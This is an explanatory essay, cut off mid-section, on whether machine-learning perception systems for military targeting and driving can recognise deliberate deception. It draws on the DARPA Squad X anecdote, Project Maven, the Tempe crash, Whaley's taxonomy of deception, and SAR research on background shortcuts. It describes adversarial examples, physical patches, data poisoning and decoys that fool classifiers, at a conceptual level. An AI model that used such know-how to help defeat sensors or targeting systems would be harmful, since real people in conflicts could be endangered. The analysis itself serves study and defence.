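# Can Perception Systems Trained on Limited Data Recognise Deliberate Deception?

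## How a learned perception system works and how it errs

A perception system is a set of sensors and software that reports what is in a scene, such as a truck at the edge of a wood, a person crossing a road, or an empty field. Most current systems use machine learning. Engineers gather images that people have labelled, rather than writing down what a truck looks like, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its labels mostly match the human ones. The result is a classifier, a program that assigns an input such as an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Armed forces use classifiers to search drone and satellite imagery for targets, and car makers use them to detect pedestrians.

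In war, opponents have good reason to try to fool a perception system, and they often use old methods such as nets, paint and dummy vehicles. Whether the system can recognise the deception depends on how it works and on the examples it learned from.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran into the problem in its Squad X programme, which was developing sensors and robots to warn infantry of people approaching. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it with quotations from Phil Root of DARPA. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, Root turned the test into a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.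 According to Business Insider, the Marines put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and set off towards it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind a stripped fir tree. Root recalled that the system detected none of the eight Marines.

This anecdote comes from one participant, with no published data behind it, and retellings disagree on the units (WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) has the somersaults covering 300 yards). DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) confirms that Root managed the programme and that it tested cameras and ground radar with Marines in the California desert in early 2019, but does not mention the game. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result was no guide to what AI could do by 2023. The error is still easy to explain, because the training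 data showed people walking around in front of the sensor, and a person who is somersaulting, or hidden by a box or a fir tree, looks quite different.

### From sensor to action

When a drone captures an image of a truck parked under trees, the software receives the image as a grid of numbers. What those numbers measure depends on the sensor. An ordinary camera measures the visible light that a scene reflects, so it needs daylight or lamps. A heat sensor measures the infrared radiation that objects give off. At night, a running engine stands out against cold ground, but the same truck can be hard to distinguish from its surroundings once it has cooled to the temperature of the soil.

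Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from many points along its path into one image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. Brightness in the image shows how strongly a surface reflects the pulse back to the radar. Man-made objects tend to look bright because they have smooth reflective surfaces and many right angles, according to *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. People need special training to read SAR images, which makes it attractive to use AI instead.

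An object detector then searches the grid and draws a box around each place where it finds an object. For each box a classifier computes features, which are numerical measures of patterns in the image. Some respond to edges or patches of texture, others to combinations of these, such as a dark curve under a straight line. Nobody picks these features by hand; they come out of training. (In many designs one neural network does both the finding and the naming.)

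The classifier computes a raw score *z* for each class from the features, then usually converts these into confidence scores with a formula called softmax. The confidence for class *k* is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes *j*. With raw scores of 3 for truck, 1 for car and 0 for bush, the confidence for truck is 0.84. The confidences always add up to 1, even for an object that belongs to none of the classes, so one class may still get a high confidence. A confidence of 0.84 does not establish that the program is right 84 times in 100; somebody has to check that separately.

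Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the minimum score a detection needs to be passed on. If it is 0.7, the system passes on the detection of the truck but drops a faint shape that scores 0.5. Software may then compare the result with reports from other sensors, and a person may review it before anyone acts.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US military now runs these last links. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into intelligence and targeting. Its computer-vision models mark possible targets in live drone or satellite video with a yellow box. A human validates the label, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the strike from the same screen. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed the system data from 179 sources. In the first 24 hours of the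 war with Iran in 2026, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets.

How much a confidence score helps the reviewer is unclear. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, finds little doctrine for handling such scores. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) recommends that a system alert its user when a result is ambiguous or its confidence is low. That would help against a deception that lowers the score, but not one that leaves it high.

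A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 left an unusually full record of how such a chain processed one object. A test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructed the car's outputs moment by moment. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. Using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, the system then changed the label to "other", back to "vehicle", and back and forth between the two for about a second. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it labelled her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it kept failing to predict that she was crossing into the car's lane.

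The system detected a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second because Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator, who was the last safeguard, had been streaming a television show on a phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

No one was trying to deceive the car in Tempe. Zhang and colleagues infer from the record that the software relied on each sensor as its reports came in, rather than truly combining them. The NTSB describes software that combined three sensor systems, giving priority to some sensors and to recent observations. On either account, the car had the object in view for more than five seconds, and the errors came from how the system classified the object and how later stages used that classification.

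### Training, testing and counting errors

Before a classifier goes into use, engineers split their labelled images into a training set, which shapes the classifier's features, and a test set, which they keep out of training. The accuracy that papers and manufacturers report is the share of the test set that the classifier labels correctly. Testing on held-back images exposes a program that has merely memorised its examples. It reveals much less when those images come from the same cameras, places and weeks as the training images, as they usually do. If DARPA's engineers had kept one of the six walking days for testing, their system could have scored well on it.

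Even with no opponent present, a system's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. On MSTAR, a public set of small SAR images that each show one centred vehicle, Zhang and colleagues report published accuracies above 99% for telling ten vehicle types apart. They then trained a model on the same vehicles placed in larger scenes, where it had to find each vehicle as well as identify its type. It reached 57% on mean average precision, a stricter measure that counts both location and type. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the second task is much closer to what a drone or satellite has to do.

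Weather can reduce accuracy just as much. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and only 30% in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures repeated in the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Those figures are now out of date, as CSIS describes dramatic improvement in the Maven software since then.

Accuracy also hides which way the errors go. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 small images, 100 of which contain a military vehicle (the counts are invented):

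| | Flagged as a vehicle | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| No vehicle | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |

When 10% of the images contain a vehicle, the classifier is 94.5% accurate. It misses 10% of the vehicles and raises a false alarm on 5% of the empty images, so a third of its flags are wrong. If only 10 images in 10,000 contain a vehicle, the same error rates produce 9 correct flags and about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2 flags in 100 are then right, because vehicles are so much rarer.

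A deceiver can cause either kind of error. Hiding something real produces misses, while a decoy, an object or signal made to be taken for something real, produces false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that large numbers of false alarms tie up the human reviewers, at least until the defender is forced to ignore the AI altogether. Lowering the threshold catches more half-hidden trucks but also lets more decoys through, and raising it does the reverse.

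Because the counts depend on the threshold, researchers often report a score that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of real vehicles found against the share of empty images wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains it more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If three vehicles score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two empty images score 0.6 and 0.1, the vehicle scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a vehicle with an empty image, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't account for how rare vehicles are in the field and, like accuracy, it covers only the kinds of example included in the test.

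### When an error can kill

A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can lead to death or serious injury. Examples include the Tempe car and military targeting, where a false alarm can lead forces to fire on the wrong people and a miss can let an attack through. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that engineers judge safety-critical and defence systems against accepted thresholds of risk, a practice that goes back to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. Governments have not agreed on such thresholds for AI.

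A correct detection can also lead to harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts an episode from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven flagged a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected the claim. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which was all it had to do. If the survivor is also right, people misjudged what the vehicle was, and the flag prompted them to act.

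### The argument

The case against relying on such systems in the face of an enemy runs in five steps:

1. A classifier learns only what separates the classes in its training data.
2. Military training data are narrow and hold few deceptions.
3. A deceiver chooses what the sensor will receive after studying the system.
4. So good test scores are weak evidence of how the system will perform under deception.
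5. Combat leaves too little time for checks from outside the classifier to make up the difference.

*War Elephants* (2024), an essay on combat AI, states that models can act only on what they have been trained on, and that a good one generalises within its training but probably not outside it. A model trained to distinguish trucks from bushes in a set of photographs may rely on the shape of the truck, or on a shortcut such as the road under the truck.

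Pierson describes labelled military imagery as scattered across classification levels and organisations, often out of reach of the developers who need it for retraining. This account of how narrow the data is is more credible because *Sensing the Threat* argues for using more computer vision and calls the technology mature. Targeting can require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and models built on fixed data sets risk going out of date quickly as adversaries modify equipment and practise deception.

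Studying the system can be technical work. Zhang and colleagues expect an attacker to gather intelligence on a model's design and training data before building adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by calculation so that a classifier misclassifies them. Studying the system can also take very little effort. The Marines knew what the robot had been trained on because they had spent six days supplying the data.

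The claim about test scores is meant to follow from these premises. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) makes the milder claim that an AI that passes its tests in one scenario might not generalise to others. Deception makes this problem worse because the opponent chooses the scenario.

Even then, a classifier that is easy to fool might do little harm if a second sensor and a patient analyst check its output. The step about time is meant to rule this out. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compares future combat with stock trading, where no human can intervene within milliseconds.

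Someone could object to the conclusion on several grounds. Classifiers may learn more than the training classes strictly require, and testers can include deceptions in the test set. Software might also flag a deceptive input by itself, in which case the shortage of time would matter much less.

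## What deception is, and what it would mean for a machine to recognise it

Uber's car misclassified the pedestrian in Tempe, and DARPA's robot missed the Marines under the cardboard box, but only the Marines were trying to cause the error. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception in war, made this difference part of his definition, which *Demystifying Deception Technology* (Fraunholz, Duque Anton and colleagues, 2018) summarises as a misperception that someone else induces on purpose. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) distinguishes deception from illusions, from misperceptions that people bring on themselves, and from those that others cause by accident.

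Most accounts in the social sciences also require intent, according to Chadwick and Stanyer (2021), but usage varies. Even Bell and Whaley (1991), in *Cheating and Deception*, count the chameleon as a deceiver, though it changes colour without planning to mislead. For a military system, intent is worth keeping in the definition because an opponent who means to mislead will notice when a trick stops working and try another, while an accidental obstruction such as mud on a lens won't adapt.

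Military definitions add a purpose. *WiP* (2024), a paper on defending computer networks, quotes the US armed forces' definition, which covers actions that deliberately mislead an adversary's decision makers so that they do, or fail to do, something that helps the mission. Monroe, a US Army master sergeant, likewise holds in the thesis *Deception* (2012) that creating a false impression is not enough and that the target has to act on it, or stay put when it should have moved. Monroe also argues that a deceiver need not use any falsehood, since an army can mislead whoever is watching by holding a real training exercise.

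All this assumes a victim with beliefs. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) notes that computer science had to widen the definition to include machines that have none. The simplest change is to replace "false belief" with "wrong output", so that someone deceives a classifier by arranging its input to make it give a wrong label. Under the US military definition, the classifier would usually be a "conduit", a channel that carries the deception to a decision maker. When Maven draws a yellow box around a rubber tank, the deception succeeds only if a person accepts the box. If the software acts by itself, its error is enough for the deception to succeed.

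### Six ways to mislead a sensor

Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell, a specialist in insurgencies, worked out a classification of deceptions in Dublin in the summer of 1979. They divide deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three forms of each. The examples below come from their book and from an article by John LeHockey, a Marine Corps major, for the U.S. Naval Institute.

| Form | What the deceiver does | Example | Usual error |
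|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (hides) | Blends the object into its background | A rubber coating on German submarines weakened their sonar echo | Miss |
| Repackaging (hides) | Adds or removes features so that the object looks like something else | Canvas or rubber trucks placed over tanks | Miss |
| Dazzling (hides) | Confuses an observer who knows that something is there | Searchlights shone at the enemy's lines during a night attack | Miss, or a wrong reading of number, speed or type |
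| Mimicking (shows) | Copies features of something else | F-4 fighters over Vietnam, disguised electronically as slower F-105s | False alarm for the thing copied |
| Inventing (shows) | Creates a false object or signal | Rubber tanks, dummy radio traffic | False alarm |
| Decoying (shows) | Offers a misleading alternative | An air strike with jamming and radar, to draw attention from a landing elsewhere | False alarm in one place, miss in another |

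In this scheme, a rubber tank counts as inventing, although most people would call it a decoy. Decoying is closer to what a quarterback does when he looks left and runs right.

The last column is only a rule of thumb. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), a survey of deception in computer security, lists a real object as present in masking, repackaging, dazzling and decoying, and as absent in mimicking and inventing. That roughly matches the split between misses and false alarms, but the Vietnam example doesn't fit. The North Vietnamese lost seven MiGs in 12 minutes because they mistook real aircraft of another type for F-105s, which was both a false alarm for F-105s and a miss for the other type. A tank disguised as a canvas truck also produces two errors, a missed tank and a truck that isn't there, but only the first matters in a search for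 tanks. Whether a wrong label counts as a miss or a false alarm depends on what the system is meant to detect.

Deception doesn't always involve a wrong label. In 1944 German crews flew captured American B-17 bombers close to US formations to gather intelligence. A classifier trained on aircraft types would have correctly labelled them B-17s. The error was to assume that a B-17 had an American crew.

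Whaley came to see hiding and showing as two sides of one act. *Unlikely Bedfellows?* (Pappa and Dirie, 2025) quotes an example from one of his unpublished works, in which a man who buries his gold coins hides his wealth and also shows himself to be poor. In *Cheating and Deception*, by contrast, hiding almost never involves showing. The coin example fits classifiers well. Softmax confidences add up to 1, so lowering the confidence in "truck" raises the confidence in at least one other class, such as "bush".

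Bell thought masking and mimicking were the most effective forms. Whaley agreed, and thought dazzling and decoying were the weakest. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* ranks the forms in the same order by likely success. The ranking is plausible for machines too, since a dazzled sensor produces odd readings that someone might investigate, while good masking leaves nothing to investigate. But it is a judgement about human victims. Whaley tested the scheme by sorting an exhaustive list of magic tricks into it, though the National Research Council points out that other people might sort them differently.

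Some cases also change category as they unfold. In *Macbeth*, an army advances on the castle behind branches cut from Birnam Wood. Bell and Whaley class this as masking while nobody notices the soldiers, and as dazzling once the wood begins to move. The Marine who walked up to DARPA's robot behind a fir tree did much the same. The tree would have looked ordinary in a single image, and only comparing images over time could have revealed that it was getting closer.

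### Errors without a deceiver

A classifier can make mistakes without anyone trying to deceive it. Random noise is chance variation in a sensor's readings, like the grain in a photograph taken at night. A sensor fault is a defect in the equipment, such as a cracked lens or a heat camera that has lost its calibration. Even when the sensor works perfectly, the classifier may mislabel an innocent object because nothing like it appeared in the training data. Any of these can produce the same wrong label as deliberate deception.

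Chance and deception differ in how often they hit a classifier's weak spot. Suppose a classifier misreads a truck from one viewing angle in 1,000. If trucks park at random, that angle will come up in about one in 1,000 images, so a large, honest test would put the error rate from this weakness at 0.1%. A deceiver who knows about the angle can park every truck that way before the drone passes.

A sensor's output may not show whether a disturbance is deliberate or accidental. Jamming, for example, is noise that someone makes on purpose, but on a screen it can look like a failing receiver.

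Corrupted training data cause harm earlier, while the model is learning. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019) warns that machines that learn from experience in the field may learn from images that someone labelled carelessly or that an enemy planted to mislead them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks by stage. Poisoning manipulates what a model learns from, while evasion presents a trained model with a misleading input. Deliberate poisoning loosely meets Whaley's definition, since someone causes wrong outputs on purpose. But the deceiver has tampered with the training data rather than the scene, so a truck parked in plain view can get the wrong label with nothing in the image to reveal the attack.

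### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by calculation to fool a classifier, have an exact definition. If f(x) is the class that a classifier correctly assigns to an image x, an adversarial example is an altered image x + δ, where δ is the list of changes to the pixels, for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) although the right label has not changed. In the best-known version the changes must be small, often meaning that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each value can change by at most 8, which most people would not notice.

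An adversarial patch, by contrast, can be as conspicuous as its maker likes, but it has to stay within one area of the scene, as a sticker on a sign or a printed panel on a roof does. Because the patch is a physical object, it also has to work at different distances and angles from the camera and in different light.

Both count as deception under the adjusted definition, because someone else made the output wrong on purpose. They are unusual in that they target a perception system rather than a person. Someone looking at the altered image may see nothing odd, and someone looking at the patch sees a strange pattern on an object that is still easy to recognise.

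Bell and Whaley's account of mimicry helps explain how this is possible. A deceiver copies only the characteristics the trick requires. A duck call reproduces one feature of a duck, and that can be enough to fool other ducks. The book also describes a Toronto family who kept drawing a dead relative's pension. He had been illiterate and had endorsed his cheques with a thumbprint, so they preserved his thumb. The fraud lasted until 1979, when a door-to-door survey of pensioners exposed it.

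A classifier may rely on different features from the ones people use. An attacker who matches the classifier's features doesn't also have to fool a person, just as the family never had to produce a living pensioner. Conversely, paint that hides a truck from a human observer may do little against a classifier that responds to other features.

Vassilev and colleagues list altered images that made cars swerve towards oncoming traffic, stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs, and glasses that led systems to misidentify their wearers. The stop sign is an example of repackaging, since the real sign is still there with features added. According to *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, such attacks were once an amusement, but by 2019 they worked in real settings without inside knowledge of the system and were very hard to detect in isolation.

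### Some hard cases

Suppose an inflatable tank stands in a field with a heater inside, so that it looks real to both an ordinary camera and a heat sensor. This is deception by inventing, and a classifier that labels the inflatable "tank" raises a false alarm. If the same inflatable stood in the manufacturer's showroom with its heater running, among visitors who knew what it was, the classifier might well make the same mistake, but nobody would be deceiving anyone. Even a program that recognised inflatable tanks perfectly would be recognising a kind of object, which is the same in both places, so it could not tell from the object alone whether anyone was trying to deceive.

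Suppose the crew of a working tank hang loose fabric and false seams on it so that it looks like an inflatable. A classifier that labels it "tank" is right, but the deception still succeeds if an analyst, or a deception detector (any method meant to flag misleading inputs), dismisses the tank as a fake. Bell and Whaley discuss the old adage that the truth is the safest lie. Fraunholz and colleagues describe a similar idea in computer security, a proposal to make real computers look like honeypots, which are traps for intruders, so that attackers leave them alone. Its author expected real honeypots to start imitating the fake ones in turn.

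Adding a deception detector may not fix the problem, because a deceiver can target the detector too. If the detector wrongly flags the disguised tank as a fake, the whole system misses a real tank.

A third case involves no trick. A farmer drives a new type of beet harvester across a field, and a classifier whose training data included no such machine labels it a rocket launcher. This false alarm could be lethal, but the farmer has no idea that anyone is watching. A method that flags unusual inputs ought to flag the harvester. But if the operators take the flag as a sign of deception, they will wrongly suspect the farmer.

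Two images of a column of trucks by a river could be identical in every pixel even though only one shows a deception. In one, a commander has parked the trucks there to suggest a crossing that will never take place. In the other, the drivers have stopped for lunch. A classifier computes its output from the pixels, so it must treat the two images alike, however much data it was trained on. Adding randomness could produce different answers but could not favour the right one. Bell and Whaley's ideal of masking is a penny hidden among other pennies, where only the person who put it there knows that it is different. The trucks are an example of this, because they are real and only the conclusion that the commander wants someone to draw is false.

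The same point can be put in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule,

P(staged | image) = P(image | staged) × P(staged) / P(image).

If the image is equally likely whether or not the scene is staged, then P(image | staged) equals P(image), so P(staged | image) equals P(staged), the probability before anyone looked. If 1 in 50 such columns is staged, the answer is 2% for both images. If a prisoner then reveals that half the columns in this sector are staged, the answer rises to 50%, even though the images are the same.

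Intent can leave evidence in the pixels even though it isn't itself in them, because staged scenes are rarely perfect. Suppose crews stage scenes by carrying dummy trucks into place, and fresh wheel tracks are missing from 40% of staged scenes but only 4% of genuine ones (all these figures are invented). An image without tracks then raises the probability of staging from 2% to about 17%. A classifier could learn to use that evidence, but it would need examples of staged scenes, and a deceiver who hears about the missing tracks can add tracks.

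### Unusual, contradictory or intended

"Recognising deception" can therefore mean at least three things, and they call for different information.

A machine might recognise that an input is unusual, which requires a record of usual inputs and a way to measure how far a new one departs from them. A classifier can in principle supply both by itself, because its features summarise the training data. The beet harvester should stand out on such a measure, and an adversarial patch might. The captured B-17 would not, because it is an ordinary image of a B-17.

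A machine might also recognise that its sources contradict each other. To do this, it needs at least two reports about the same object and some knowledge of how they normally relate. The reports could come from a camera and a radar, from one camera at different times, or from an image and a map. A classifier that receives one image at a time cannot make the comparison, but engineers can build a larger system that does. A check of this kind ended the Toronto fraud, when somebody went to the door. A contradiction doesn't reveal its cause, since a broken heat camera will also disagree with a working ordinary one. Agreement doesn't prove much against a careful opponent either, since the heater in the inflatable tank is there to make the two sensors agree.

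To recognise that someone intends to mislead, a machine would need information about who could have arranged the scene, what they know about the sensors watching it, and what they would gain if the observer acted on it. Dudley Clarke, who led British deception planning in Cairo during the Second World War, learned the importance of that last point from his first plan, in Abyssinia. He wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south and move troops there. They believed the attack was coming, but they pulled back in the south and sent what troops they could spare to the north, where the British meant to attack. According to LeHockey's retelling for the U.S. Naval Institute, Clarke's staff from then on asked generals what they wanted the enemy to do, never what they wanted him to think.

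Judging intent means reversing Clarke's question. An analyst who sees the trucks by the river has to ask what their own side would do about a crossing there, and who would benefit from that response. The answer depends on both sides' plans, which the image doesn't show. Human analysts can't see intent in pixels either, so they rely on other knowledge. A classifier given only the image can't estimate intent, but a machine that also had intelligence reports, a history of the sector and a model of the opponent might, and the case of the identical images doesn't rule that out.

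Engineers might get around the problem by adding a class called "decoy" and training the classifier on labelled images of inflatable tanks. The classifier would not detect intent, as the showroom case shows, but a commander deciding whether to fire a missile may not need to know anyone's intentions. It would be useful only as long as new decoys shared the features that distinguished the old ones in training.

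## What a classifier learns from limited data

The first two steps of the argument are that a classifier learns only what separates the classes in its training data, and that military datasets are narrow and contain few examples of deception.

A classifier can learn any cue that lowers its error during training. Suppose engineers photograph tanks on sand and trucks on grass. The shape of the vehicle separates the two classes, but so does the colour of the ground, which is easier to compute. The labels do not indicate which cue the engineers intended. A classifier that relies on ground colour will correctly classify test images with the same pairings, but will mistake a tank on grass for a truck.

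The colour of the ground is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not part of the object. Geirhos and colleagues described the pattern in 2020. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) summarises it as networks taking the easiest available cue, which often isn't the intended one. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) mentions a case in which a classifier used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. In war, a shortcut makes deception easier. If a classifier recognises tanks by the sand under them, moving them to different ground may hide them better than painting them would.

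### Counting images and counting conditions

A large data set can still be limited if its images are too alike. MSTAR, the public radar set on which classifiers score above 99%, holds 14,557 images, nearly all of which show one of ten military vehicles. In the standard test, engineers train a classifier on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, then test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The vehicles stood on grass, and most of the public images come from the same location, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so ten thousand more from the same location would add little. Majumder (2024), in *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, argues that more samples are not always better and calls for labelled examples that cover different angles, noise and backgrounds.

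Each of these conditions multiplies the number of images needed. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten vehicles at every half degree around the vehicle and at three downward angles, which comes to 21,600 images. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) added 30 variants of the ground surface, which raised the total to 648,000. Five positions of the gun turret would bring it to more than three million, without counting open doors or camouflage nets. Both papers conclude that collecting enough real measurements is infeasible.

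Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, and their account shows how much work even modest coverage takes. The set covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four downward angles and in two radar bands. Eight people spent six months collecting the data, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four more months on the labels. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and finds 97,375 in the public release. Most flights took place at night, in light wind and without rain. The design varies vehicles, scenes and sensor settings, but not camouflage or decoys.

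All this work used hired vehicles that stayed where the researchers put them, whereas an enemy will move its missile launchers. The public data therefore support the second step of the argument quite well. Armed forces may hold broader classified collections, but Pierson describes labelled imagery as scattered across organisations, which suggests that developers often can't get access to them.

### Recognising a vehicle that isn't there

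Shaya, of Arizona State University, measured how much of a radar classifier's accuracy depends on the vehicle. The experiment uses several versions of square images 128 pixels wide. The full version keeps the whole image, the background-only version sets a square containing the vehicle to zero, and the target-only version sets everything outside such a square to zero. A separate network is trained and tested on each version, so the blanked area is present in training as well as in testing. The network is ConvNeXt-Small, a standard design pretrained on ordinary photographs, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

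| Test | Full image | Background only | Target only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, training and test images from the same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, trained on two simple scenes, checked on held-out images from them | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| The same networks on three new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

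On MSTAR, the blanked square was 96 pixels wide, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground around the edge. The network classified the missing vehicle correctly from that frame alone almost three times in four. Blanking a smaller, 64-pixel square gave nearly the same accuracy (74.9%), so the information is spread through the ground and isn't a trace of the vehicle's outline. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are off-centre, so the position of the blanked square might have revealed the class. Shaya trained another network on the position alone, and it reached 5.2% accuracy.

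The background-only network had nothing else to learn from, so these figures show how much information the background holds but not how much of it a network uses when the vehicle is also in the image. Older work on MSTAR addresses that question. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in 2004 that several recognition methods scored well by relying on ground that the training and test images shared. When Belloni and colleagues later removed the ground from only the test images, the accuracy of a classifier trained on whole images fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they masked the vehicle instead (27%).

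Li and colleagues measured the background's contribution using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. They treated the vehicle, shadow and ground as the players and averaged how much each changed the score when it was added to the others. The ground's share of the credit ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. In the largest network, the ground's share was 50% and the vehicle's was 27%.

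Radar researchers have known about this problem for two decades, and *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, lists it among the major deficiencies of the MSTAR dataset. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) still describes current models as focusing on the ground and losing much of their accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds.

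In Shaya's test, the network was trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images from a factory, a city and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8% in the new scenes, then rose by 8 points when the network saw only the vehicle. The background was no longer a useful cue and was misleading the network.

But target-only accuracy also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%, so the background explains only a small part of the loss. This fall may be partly because the target-only square is 80 pixels wide while a typical vehicle's box is 45 by 45, which leaves about two-thirds of the square as ground. The vehicle's own radar image also changes with its surroundings, so a network can learn the vehicle itself but only as it appears on bare soil. Liu and colleagues describe buildings that block the radar's view of a vehicle and trees whose echoes overlap the vehicle's. In the 2026 simulations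 by Camus and colleagues, leaving variation in the ground surface out of the training data lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, because the pulses bounce between ground and vehicle.

The first step of the argument is still correct that nothing in training favours the features that carry over, but it needs one correction. Some of what a classifier learns does carry over, since 22.8% is nine times chance.

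### Angles, gaps and confident errors

Shaya also tested the effect of viewing angle, holding the training data at 230 images per vehicle type. Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For a test at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0% accuracy, while dividing the images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%, because fewer images came from the angle that mattered most.

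Adding training images of only some vehicle types at a new angle reduced accuracy on the others. Shaya trained networks on images of all 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees and 30 of those types at 60 degrees, then tested them at 60. The networks correctly identified the ten types without 60-degree images only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% accuracy when no type had images at that angle. They assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten types to one of the other 30, whereas uniform guessing would have assigned 75%. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had learned to use a steep angle as a shortcut, treating it as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30 types seen from that angle. Accuracy on those 30 types was 69%, so a user would have little reason to suspect a gap. The networks could not answer "unknown", a limitation that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs try to remove.

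An Air Force test went wrong in a similar way. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using data from a sensor that viewed the ground obliquely. It then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost straight above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

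The 90% was the program's own confidence, although people often retell it as the accuracy the Air Force believed the system had. Air Force Times places the result in "real conditions", while Defense One describes a test. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, and the Air Force published no data, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the drop. It is at least plausible that the angle alone could cause a drop that large, since Shaya's networks scored 22.4% when trained at 15 degrees and tested at 60.

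Defense One's article also explains why armed forces find it harder than car makers to solve the problem by collecting more data. They may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little of anything else, and pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

Shaya's paper has one author, and its main results come from one network design with one training recipe. The angle results come from small training sets, and Shaya acknowledges that more angles might help if each had plenty of images. The scene result, however, has independent support. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on the same change of scene, and the best reached 33.6%.

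### How many examples robustness takes

Small, calculated alterations can increase the amount of data a classifier needs even when its training images come from the right places. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a very simple model. An image is a list of d numbers. Each of the two classes has a typical image, θ for class +1 and its negative for class −1, and every example is the typical image of its class plus random noise:

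x = yθ + noise, where y is +1 or −1.

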